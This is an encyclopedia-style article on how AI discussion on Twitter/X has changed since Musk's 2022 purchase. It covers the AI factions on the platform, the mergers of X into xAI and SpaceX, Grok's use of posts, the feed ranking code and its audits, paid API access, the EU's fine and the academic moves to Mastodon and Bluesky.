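# AI Discussion on Twitter/X Since Elon Musk's Takeover in October 2022

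## Twitter's AI community, the sale, and the merger into xAI

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 for $44 billion and renamed it X in July 2023. Its users include AI Twitter, an informal network of AI researchers, laboratory staff, founders, policy people and commentators who discuss artificial intelligence there. They are a tiny share of all users, but some of them build the largest AI models or work on regulating them, and they use the platform to learn of new results and argue about AI's dangers. Since the purchase, Musk has changed who gets a verification badge, how the platform ranks posts, what moderators remove and who may collect posts in bulk. He has also founded an AI company, xAI, and merged X into it in March 2025. Most studies of these changes measured X as a whole, or academics of every discipline, so there is little evidence about AI discussion in particular.

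### AI Twitter before the sale

Researchers and technology executives were an influential part of Twitter long before Musk bought it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*. Axios describes an AI community that uses the network to share papers, new models, demonstrations and hiring news and to debate technical questions, often before the rest of the press covers them.

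Twitter's design suited this kind of discussion. Accounts are public unless their owners lock them, and anyone can follow a public account without permission. A doctoral student could read posts by a laboratory's chief scientist, see a paper the day it was announced, and post an objection under the announcement for other readers to see. Staff at competing companies read the same threads.

The Axios account is a reporter's description. It doesn't count how many researchers took part, and most of its examples come from after the sale, such as the researcher Andrej Karpathy's coining of "vibe coding" in a 2025 post. An earlier example involves Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In February 2020, after the journalist Karen Hao published a long profile of the company, Musk replied on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open imo"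 and that his confidence in Dario Amodei, then its research director, was "not high" on safety. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In September 2020, after OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft, Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* (Bernard, 2023) collects these exchanges.

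### The three camps

AI safety advocates want to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. Much of their thinking goes back to longtermism, the view that future people matter morally as much as those alive today, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined the danger from a machine that surpasses human intellect. Musk recommended the book and signed the camp's best-known public appeal, a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the camp's more alarmed writers, argued in TIME the same week that stopping AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

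Another group of critics focuses on harm AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, a former Google research scientist, and her collaborators have warned that language models reproduce the bias in their training text and that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Their dispute with the safety advocates is also about funding. Bernard reports that Gebru objected that philanthropists worried about a speculative superintelligence were funding the laboratories that rushed out ever more powerful models, and so were adding to present harm.

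Accelerationists think the danger is in delaying AI. They argue that if AI will save lives, slowing it down will lead to deaths, and that people alive now owe it to later generations to speed up research. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement that takes this view furthest, grew on Twitter. Its most prominent ally is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm helped finance Musk's purchase of the company. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quoted in Prospect, lists "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas that hold technology back.

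This division into factions is approximate. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) has the same first two groups, but describes the rest as people concerned with business revenue or national security. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* recalls that the term once meant practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. In June 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared it to "election integrity", a phrase everyone endorses but each speaker defines differently. Musk is hard to place in any of these groupings. Bernard guesses that Musk cares about a superintelligence that might end humanity and has little patience with the everyday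 moderation of what software or users produce.

### From the purchase to SpaceX

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Musk completes the $44 billion purchase of Twitter |
| 4 November 2022 | Twitter begins layoffs that remove about half its staff |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI, which launches in public on 12 July |
| 23 July 2023 | Musk renames Twitter X |
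| November 2023 | Musk announces Grok, xAI's language model |
| December 2023 | Grok reaches X's top tier of paying subscribers |
| December 2024 | X opens Grok, with limits, to users who do not pay |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI, and X with it |

The events in the top three rows took place within 34 days, which makes it hard to isolate the takeover's effect on AI discussion. Twitter changed owners and lost half its workforce. (Musk told the BBC the following April that he had cut the staff from about 8,000 to under 1,500.) Then ChatGPT turned AI from a specialist subject into a general one. If there were many more posts about AI in the six months after the sale than in the six months before, from many more people and in a worse temper, ChatGPT could have caused all of those changes even under the old management. A mixture of ChatGPT, thinner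 moderation and new ranking software could also have caused them, and a simple before-and-after count can't show which explanation is right.

Separating the effects of ChatGPT from those of Musk's new rules requires comparing AI discussion on Twitter with AI discussion on another site, which ChatGPT affected but the rules did not, or with another subject on Twitter, which the rules affected but ChatGPT affected much less. Neither comparison fully isolates one cause, partly because some of the people who left Twitter continued their arguments on the other sites.

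Musk founded xAI in the same month as the letter calling for a six-month pause, and ITPro Today reported that some in the industry suspected the delay would help him catch up. Safety advocates were divided when the company announced its plans in July. Leong (2023), in *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI Safety?*, pointed out that its only listed adviser was Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and asked whether people in the field should apply for jobs there. Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on the post, expected xAI to have a mildly good influence at first and a worse one within a couple of years. He argued that every other laboratory with similar ambitions had begun with cautious intentions but then joined a race for more capable models.

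The March 2025 merger was an all-stock deal. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). At those prices, X's shareholders would have received about 29% of the combined company, XAI Holdings. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) valued the new company at more than $100 billion before debt. Musk said he merged the companies to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent." Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, doubted that users would notice, since xAI was already training its models on their posts.

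The valuations deserve some caution because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller and, as Ortutay notes, neither company had to publish its finances. In October 2024, Fidelity, whose funds held a stake in X, valued the company at 79% below the purchase price. Four months later, Musk was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $44 billion, the price he had paid. The merger valued X at $45 billion including debt, which let him present the purchase as having held its value, though no outside buyer had tested that figure.

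Ten months after the X merger, SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, giving 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI, including X, at $250 billion. Musk's explanation for this deal focused more on space than on social media. He wanted a "vertically integrated innovation engine", and he has talked of putting data centres in orbit. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon (2026) in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump asked for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

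None of this reduced Musk's control of the platform. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk would still control the outcome of shareholder votes after the company's public offering, because one class of stock carries ten votes a share.

### How posts reach Grok

A post on X can reach Grok through training or retrieval. In training, xAI adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well, which shapes how Grok writes and what it knows in general. In retrieval, software fetches recent posts when somebody asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question, so Grok can discuss something that happened ten minutes ago.

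X's legal basis for training AI on posts is the licence that users grant by posting. Its privacy policy had allowed AI training since 2023, and X added this to its terms of service from 15 November 2024, as Maruf reported in *X changed its terms of service to let its AI train*. The licence lets X analyse users' text for "machine learning and artificial intelligence models, whether generative or another type". Under the rest of the clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, X may also pass posts to other companies and owes users no payment for any of these uses.

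It is unclear whether users can refuse to let X train AI on their data. Social Media Today wrote in 2024 that nobody could opt out except people in the European Union, whose data X was not then using for training. X's notice of the changes, however, pointed users to instructions for controlling whether Grok trains on their data. These accounts can both be true, because accepting the licence is a condition of having an account, while the control is a setting that X could withdraw. Fortune (2024) found that X promised an opt-out from sharing data with outside "collaborators" but did not explain how to use it.

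When Musk announced Grok, he advertised its retrieval, calling its real-time access to X a "massive advantage" over competitors. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*, reported this alongside his earlier threat to sue Microsoft for training on Twitter data. SpaceX made the same case to investors in 2026, describing Grok as having "continuous, proprietary access" to what people post, some 350 million items a day.

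Grok's answers then go back into the conversation when users tag it in replies, to check a claim, for example, and it answers publicly in the thread. By the time of the merger, many users were asking it to respond to posts and weigh in on arguments, according to GB News' *Elon Musk confirms $80 BILLION merger between X and xAI*. A dispute about AI policy may therefore include answers from a product whose maker has a stake in the outcome. Grok also helps label and rank posts.

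SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, out of 550 million for X and Grok together. Some reports mistakenly gave the larger number as the audience of X alone. SpaceX warns that its count of active accounts may include bots. X and Grok had roughly 6.3 million paid subscribers between them, so nearly all Grok users paid nothing.

### Who else may train on the posts

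Twitter used to sell this material to OpenAI and others. When Musk learned of this in December 2022, he tweeted that he had put OpenAI's access to the database "on pause" and wanted to understand the company's governance and revenue plans. He wrote that OpenAI had begun as an open-source non-profit and was no longer either. A New York Times report, which the Las Vegas Sun reprinted in April 2023, gave a financial motive, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. They said that OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year for a feed of every tweet, and that Musk thought this was too little. Bernard doubted that the cut-off would hurt OpenAI much in the short run, because it had trained GPT-3 on a fixed body of text and was rumoured to be training GPT-4 already.

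The general ban came on 4 June 2025, ten weeks after the merger with xAI, when X added a line to its developer agreement, the contract for outside programmers who use its data. The line forbids them to use posts, or the interface that delivers posts in bulk, to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". These are the large general-purpose models that xAI and its competitors build. X (2025) kept the line in its October revision. iAfrica observed that the company had been loosening its rules for outside training only months before the ban. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, thought the likely purpose was to keep the competitive value of the posts for X's own models, perhaps with room for exclusive deals. The timing fits that reading, and so does the user licence, which still lets X give posts to companies of its choosing.

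### An owner who competes with the laboratories

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories therefore argue in public on a platform that belongs to a competitor. The competitor can train its model on their posts, but their employers are not allowed to use the platform's developer interface to do the same. The competitor also decides how the platform ranks their posts and how much researchers pay to study the results. Twitter's previous owners also had commercial interests, but they did not sell a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT.

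Musk has a motive to favour xAI in the ranking of posts, for example, but showing that he had done so would require measuring the ranking. xAI is also only partly a rival to other AI companies, because its parent sells to them. Anthropic has agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use xAI's Colossus data centres, according to Social Media Today's report on SpaceX's filing. That is more than eight times X's advertising revenue in 2025.

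## How X decides which posts are seen

X opens by default on the For You feed, in which software chooses the posts and their order. Musk could use the feed to favour xAI over its rivals without anyone noticing. X has published parts of this software since March 2023, so outsiders can check some of its rules. The rules cover posts on every subject, and the main studies of the feed did not examine AI posts separately.

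### One post's route through the feed

When somebody opens the For You feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A researcher's critique of a laboratory's new safety report can appear in the feed only if it is among them. In the version of the system X published in August 2026, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the reader follows, while Phoenix and SimClusters search for suitable posts from other accounts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes these components and reports that X discards duplicates, posts the reader has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old.

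Phoenix then predicts how this particular reader would respond to each candidate. It estimates the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a copied link, a mute, a report and many other actions, about sixty predictions in all according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code. X multiplies each probability *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

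X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the author, or if the post is a reply or repost from an account the reader does follow. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, but never less than 25%. X may also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place, which gives an unknown doctoral student some chance of reaching strangers.

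Fifty posts remain after scoring, and about 35 of them reach the reader. In between, X applies visibility rules, which can hide a post behind a warning or drop it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only when the reader does not follow the author. One uses a spam detector that X tuned to miss as little spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. The researcher's followers might therefore see and discuss the critique while X withholds it from everyone else.

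### What a reply is worth

Twitter first published its weights in March 2023, in a file separate from the ranking code. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called them the most important thing the release revealed about ranking. A reply carried 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the author of the post then engaged with it. (The raw weight of a like was 0.5 and that of a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*.)

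The table applies those ratios to two posts about the same AI paper, one provocative and one informative. The probabilities are invented, and the sum leaves out every other kind of response.

| Predicted response | Weight (like = 1) | Provocative post | Informative post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Reply the author engages with | 150 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
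| **Score** | | **0.67** | **0.284** |

Readers are twice as likely to like the informative post, but the provocative one scores more than twice as high because almost all of its score comes from replies. The formula did not distinguish between corrections, questions and insults in replies. It gave a large negative weight to feedback such as "not interested", so a provocative post that annoyed enough readers could score below the informative one.

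In the weights that X published in August 2026, a like still has a weight of 0.5 but a reply has only 5, so a reply now counts as much as 10 likes, down from 27. With the same invented chances of a like and a reply, the provocative post now scores 0.10 and the informative one 0.11. But if the author and reader follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, which raises the provocative post to 0.25 and the informative one to only 0.14. Many AI researchers follow one another, so the incentive to provoke may have weakened less among them than on the rest of X.

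The largest positive weight that Antipov lists, 20, is for copying a post's link. The negative weights are larger in magnitude, at −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. X multiplies the report weight by the predicted chance that a given reader will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. X also stated that it counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the reader saw the post in the home feed. This should weaken campaigns in which one AI faction shares a link and asks its members to report the post, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reports could still affect moderation or the training of the model.

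### Paying for reach

Before the sale, Twitter gave the blue checkmark to accounts it had authenticated and judged notable. Musk made it part of a paid subscription, first called Twitter Blue and now Premium. The March 2023 code multiplied subscribers' ranking scores by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for other readers.

If only the informative post's author had subscribed, that post would have scored 1.136 among followers, well ahead of the provocative post's 0.67. Among strangers, it would have scored 0.568 and still lost. If both authors had subscribed, the provocative post would have stayed ahead.

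A doubled score could have increased a post's reach less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the post and the reader. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that extra exposure changes how people respond to a post, and their responses change its later scores. Only Twitter could have measured the actual gain in reach.

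### The audit of the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that X had removed these multipliers from the code it published in September 2025, which runs to about 615,000 lines. In their audit, published in November 2026, they started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, leaving out old code that the feed no longer runs. For each component, they recorded whether an outsider could see the rule and its numbers, only the rule, only a call to a program that X had kept private, or only a name.

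One example is how a paying user's reply reaches someone who does not follow that user. X could have found the reply through any of about 35 sources. A private model called Navi then predicted 15 kinds of engagement. The code reduced the reply's score twice, once because the reader did not follow the author and once because the post was a reply, which left about 56% of the score at the default settings. The score itself could not be calculated from the released code, because all thirty engagement weights were set to zero there and X had set the real values elsewhere.

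Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running code depends on something X did not release. The missing pieces include the ranking models, the real weights and the switches that determine which components run. X also withheld the criteria for "evergreen" content, which can qualify for extra routes into feeds.

The paid badge still has some role. X passes each author's verification status to the ranking model, which may use it to raise or lower a score by an unknown amount. An older service that places paying authors first by default also remains in use for push notifications. To measure the effect, an auditor would have to run the model twice on the same post, with and without the badge, and X has not released the model. (The European Commission's €120 million fine of December 2025 was partly about the badge's misleading design, not its effect on ranking.)

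The 2025 code also introduced Grok into the feed. When X turns this part on, Grok labels posts for spam, violence, low quality and "slop", among other things. Four filters can remove posts based on these labels, and the ranking model can also use the labels. One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment.

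The release does not define "slop" or "low quality", so xAI's own model may help determine whether a post praising Claude or criticising Grok is good enough to recommend. Bekavac and Mayer did not test for bias against xAI's competitors, and could not have done so without Grok's instructions or a sample of its labels.

### The Phoenix releases of 2026

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine, in a separate repository. Its documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes a ranking model called Phoenix, adapted from the language model Grok-1, which xAI had released earlier. Phoenix uses Grok's transformer architecture, a type of neural network, to predict what a reader will do with a post. It is separate from the chatbot that answers questions on X and from the Grok labels in the 2025 code. The 2025 code also contains an earlier model named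 Phoenix, which is switched off by default.

PPC Land reported that X told developers it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers had previously written many of the rules, such as the multiplier for paying authors, and outsiders could find them in the code. Phoenix learns which posts to favour from users' behaviour, and what it learns is stored in a large set of numbers that nobody can simply read. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hamburg media institute, judged the Grok-based code less transparent than it first appears.

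In May, X added a small trained model that anyone can run on a sample of sports posts. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called it a toy with two transformer layers and said the production model was almost certainly at least ten times larger. Programmers can use the small model to confirm that the design works as X describes, but not to find out how X would rank a real post about AI.

Neither of these releases included the weights X used to rank posts. X published them on 13 August, together with its visibility rules and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, but not the production model's trained parameters. Outsiders now know that a predicted reply has a weight of 5, but not what probability Phoenix assigns to a given reader replying to a post about AI regulation. That prediction matters at least as much as the weight. Narayanan made a similar point in 2023, arguing that two models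 trained on the same data with different code will behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same code.

X says the releases let users "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). When it released the August code, X also began testing a tool that shows users which visibility labels it has put on their accounts and posts. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's engineers will also consider changes to the code that outsiders propose.

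Critics have doubted X's motives from the start. Fortune (2023) quoted the technologist Anil Dash calling the first code release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Messing noted that Twitter had just made the data needed to test the code too expensive for most researchers. But Narayanan thought it was a big deal that Twitter had published its engagement formula, which no major platform had done before.

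Nobody outside the company can yet confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July 2026 to release the whole codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers compare it with the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

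### What the feed did to its readers

Researchers can measure the feed's effects by experiment, without access to the code. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the For You feed or the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

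Before the experiment, 24% of the participants used the chronological feed. When the researchers moved some of them to For You, their opinions became more conservative than those of the people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other party didn't measurably change.

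Moving people from For You to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Sample size probably does not explain the difference, since about 3,760 people took part in that half of the experiment and about 1,200 in the other. Gauthier and colleagues attribute it to the accounts people followed. Of the users who switched to For You, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who later leave For You still follow the accounts they found there, so they keep seeing posts from them. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways that the survey missed.

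The researchers also found that posts in For You had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. For You showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Musk's ownership may not be the cause, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

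The experiment did not measure views on AI, and it tested a version of the feed that X has since replaced. Two of its effects may carry over to AI discussion, though neither has been tested there. If For You introduces a newcomer to accelerationists or safety advocates, the newcomer may follow them and keep reading them after switching it off. The shift away from news organisations could also mean that people who learn about AI mainly through X see fewer reporters and more campaigners.

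### Outside links and Substack

Much of the detailed argument about AI takes place in papers and essays on other sites, and a post on X can only point to them. In the August 2026 weights, a predicted click on an outside link counts for 0.2, less than half as much as a like and a twenty-fifth as much as a reply. The click still adds to the post's score, but a summary that keeps readers arguing on X will tend to score higher than a link that sends them to a long paper.

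In April 2023 Twitter went much further against Substack, the newsletter service that hosts Import AI, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on AI. Substack had just announced Notes, a Twitter-like feature for short posts. Within days, users could not like, reply to or retweet many posts containing Substack links, and Twitter warned people who clicked that the links might be unsafe. Musk denied that Twitter had blocked the links and accused Substack of downloading Twitter's data to build a copy of the service. Substack's chief executive denied the accusation. Twitter lifted the restrictions after a few days.

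The 2023 formula ranked posts by predicted likes, retweets and replies, so while the restrictions lasted, an author who linked to a newsletter lost the responses that help a post reach new readers. In the code released a week earlier, Messing noticed that Twitter already appeared to remove links to competitors' sites, perhaps only in posts by authors the reader did not follow. Bekavac and Mayer found remnants of those filters in the 2025 release, in code that the feed no longer runs.

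### Moderation

Moderators can remove posts, and Musk wanted them to remove fewer. In November 2022 he restored Donald Trump's account and then, after a poll of users, offered a general amnesty to suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent egregious spam. He argued that a public square should permit all lawful speech. Twitter could still refuse to promote hateful posts, a policy he called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". The August 2026 code still contains labels named after this policy, one of which can restrict a post to its author's page.

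This policy depends heavily on software and the people who maintain it, and Musk had cut both the engineering staff and the team that studied the effects of Twitter's algorithms. In *X under Musk's Leadership*, Hickey and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech in English posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and likes on hateful posts doubled. But the rise began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers could not attribute it to any particular policy. Their figures cover the whole platform and do not separate out AI discussion. If the abuse also reached AI researchers, it probably most affected those who were already targets, some of whom study bias in AI systems.

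X relies largely on Community Notes to address false or misleading posts. Twitter began testing the system as Birdwatch in 2021, and Musk expanded it. Volunteers propose corrections, called notes, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful, so one faction can't get a note shown by numbers alone. This should work well for a faked benchmark chart or an invented quotation from an AI lab's chief executive. It is of little use for disputed forecasts, such as whether advanced AI will escape human control, because the two sides don't agree on what would count as a correction.

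## Paid data access and the moves to Mastodon and Bluesky

Researchers used to study Twitter by downloading tweets through its API, which lets outside programs collect posts in bulk. Twitter launched the API in 2006 and kept it mostly free for academics until Musk put it behind a paywall in 2023. Many academics had already opened Mastodon accounts in the weeks after the sale, and others joined Bluesky in 2023 and 2024. Anyone studying what researchers say about AI now has to pay for posts from X and look for the rest on other sites.

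### What the data cost

In early February 2023, Twitter announced that free access to its API would end on 9 February. More than 100 institutions signed a letter of protest, according to *Twitter API access fees threaten research*, published by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. Twitter postponed the change several times and announced its prices on 29 March.

| Access | Price | Posts a month |
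|---|---|---|
| Academic access before the change | Free | About 100 million |
| Basic plan, 2023 | $100 a month | 10,000 |
| Enterprise plans, 2023 | $42,000 to $210,000 a month | Up to about 200 million |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | $0.005 a post | Up to 3 million |
| Enterprise plans, 2026 | Negotiated | Negotiated |

The figure for free academic access comes from Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk* (2023). Twitter kept a free plan, but programs could use it only to publish tweets, not to read them. Researchers had also been able to buy the Decahose, a live sample of a tenth of all tweets, at a low price. The most expensive enterprise plan cost about 400 times as much as the Decahose and supplied a fifth as many tweets, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data. The coalition warned that researchers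 could no longer study even the 535 members of the US Congress.

AI Twitter posed the same difficulty. If 500 researchers, executives and commentators each post once a day, they produce 15,000 posts a month, 50% more than the Basic plan allowed.

X has since made small studies cheaper. In February 2026 it began charging per item and kept free access only for public-utility apps, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) reports that the developer terms of April 2026 replaced the flat plans, which by then cost $200 and $5,000 a month. In July X charged half a cent to read a post, so the 15,000 AI posts would have cost $75. It charged a cent for each entry in a list of followers, which makes it expensive to map who follows whom. A customer who spends $200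 or more in a month can also earn credits towards xAI's API, which provides access to Grok.

Large studies remain costly. X limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000 at July's rate. Anyone who needs more must negotiate an enterprise contract.

### The effect on research

The coalition later surveyed 167 researchers affected by the new policies. According to CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023), they had cancelled or halted more than 100 projects or moved them to other platforms. About half worried about legal action if they continued to study X. The company had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that July after the group documented hate speech on the platform. The affected projects included Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, which Musk had cited when he complained about bots.

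Josephine Lukito, one of the researchers behind the survey, exaggerated when she told CJR that "all research pertaining to Twitter has effectively ended". In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. The number published each year had been growing by a median of 25%, but fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for data access. They expect a further decline, because much of the research published in 2024 probably used tweets from before the paywall.

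The paywall came at a bad time for research on AI discussion, although neither the survey nor the count of studies covers that research separately. Twitter announced the prices four months after the release of ChatGPT, in the same month as the open letter calling on laboratories to pause. Governments were starting to take an interest in AI policy, and people who built the models were arguing about it on Twitter, but most academics could no longer afford to collect large numbers of posts. Separating the effects of ChatGPT from those of the takeover requires large samples of tweets from before and after the sale, and a team that had not saved them by the spring of 2023 would have had to buy them.

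### The European Union's fine

European law may reopen some of this access. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, entitles researchers to study risks to European society using data that is already public. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, gives three grounds:

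- The paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation.
- X's archive of advertisements was too opaque and unreliable for outsiders to examine.
- X obstructed research, by banning independent collection of public posts in its terms of service and by making its official application process difficult.

Musk responded by closing the Commission's advertising account on X. This had little effect on the Commission because it had stopped paying for advertisements there two years earlier, as MediaPost noted in *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

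X then drew up a plan for the archive and for researchers' access, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, decide on their applications faster, and stop forbidding them to scrape, which means collecting posts from web pages without using the API. A board of national regulators had judged the whole plan insufficient because of its audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The plan does not cover the checkmark, for which the Commission had set a separate deadline.

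X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X and accused the Commission of extending its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Free data under the Act would help some studies of AI discussion more than others. A team tracking AI-generated falsehoods before a European election could easily show a risk to European society, but that might be harder for a team studying how accelerationists and safety advocates in San Francisco treat each other.

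### Mastodon

In the weeks after Musk bought Twitter, many dissatisfied academics tried Mastodon. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers, so no single owner can change the rules for everybody. A user joins one server and can follow people on the others.

In *Flocking to Mastodon*, Zia, He and colleagues (2023) identified 136,009 Twitter users who had opened Mastodon accounts. They found them by collecting about 2.1 million tweets from 26 October to 21 November 2022 that linked to Mastodon or mentioned leaving Twitter, then searching the tweets and the posters' profiles for Mastodon addresses. They also downloaded 16.2 million tweets by the users who had migrated. At X's July 2026 rate, those 16.2 million tweets would cost about $81,000, and a pay-per-use customer would need six months to collect them under the monthly limit.

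On average, only 6% of the accounts that a migrant followed on Twitter also moved to Mastodon. The median migrant had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, but the typical Mastodon account was only 35 days old, so the comparison is a little unfair. Some people who first joined a general server later moved to sigmoid.social, a server for AI researchers. About 4% of all migrants changed servers, usually after many of their contacts had joined the new one.

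That study ended in November 2022, too early to show who would stay. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) followed 7,542 academics for a year. They had added themselves to public lists of scholars on Mastodon by the beginning of November 2022, so they were probably keener than most. In the first month 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon, but by October 2023 only 2,398 did, a fall of 68%.

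The researchers also found Twitter accounts for 3,131 of these scholars. Nearly 80% had tweeted since the beginning of November 2023, and another 10% had locked their accounts. Wang and colleagues describe most of the group as returning to Twitter, but they looked only at the date of each person's latest tweet, so they couldn't tell who had come back and who had never left. Around 40% had stayed active on Twitter while also using Mastodon for more than seven months.

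The researchers didn't ask people why they had stopped using Mastodon. They inferred the reasons from patterns of activity and from public posts:

- **Lost audiences.** Scholars who had more followers on Twitter were more likely to give up on Mastodon, perhaps because they had more to rebuild.
- **Poor search.** Mastodon mostly limited searches to hashtags and profiles, so newcomers had trouble finding people and conversations.
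- **Uneven moderation.** Each server applied its own rules, which may have put off people used to a single policy.
- **Competition.** Bluesky and Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, were more familiar and easier to use.

Scholars who joined a server for their field or topic tended to keep posting longer. Most of the information security researchers joined one such server, and about 41% of these researchers were still posting after eleven months, compared with a quarter of the whole group.

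AI researchers had at least two specialised Mastodon servers, sigmoid.social and dair-community.social, the second of which belongs to Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. These servers might have helped researchers stay on Mastodon, but Wang and colleagues do not give separate figures for either one. People with accounts on the institute's server may also have kept using Twitter.

### Bluesky

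Bluesky, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey helped start, works much like Twitter did before the sale. It required an invitation until February 2024, and its biggest wave of academics joined that November, when Donald Trump won the US presidential election with Musk's support.

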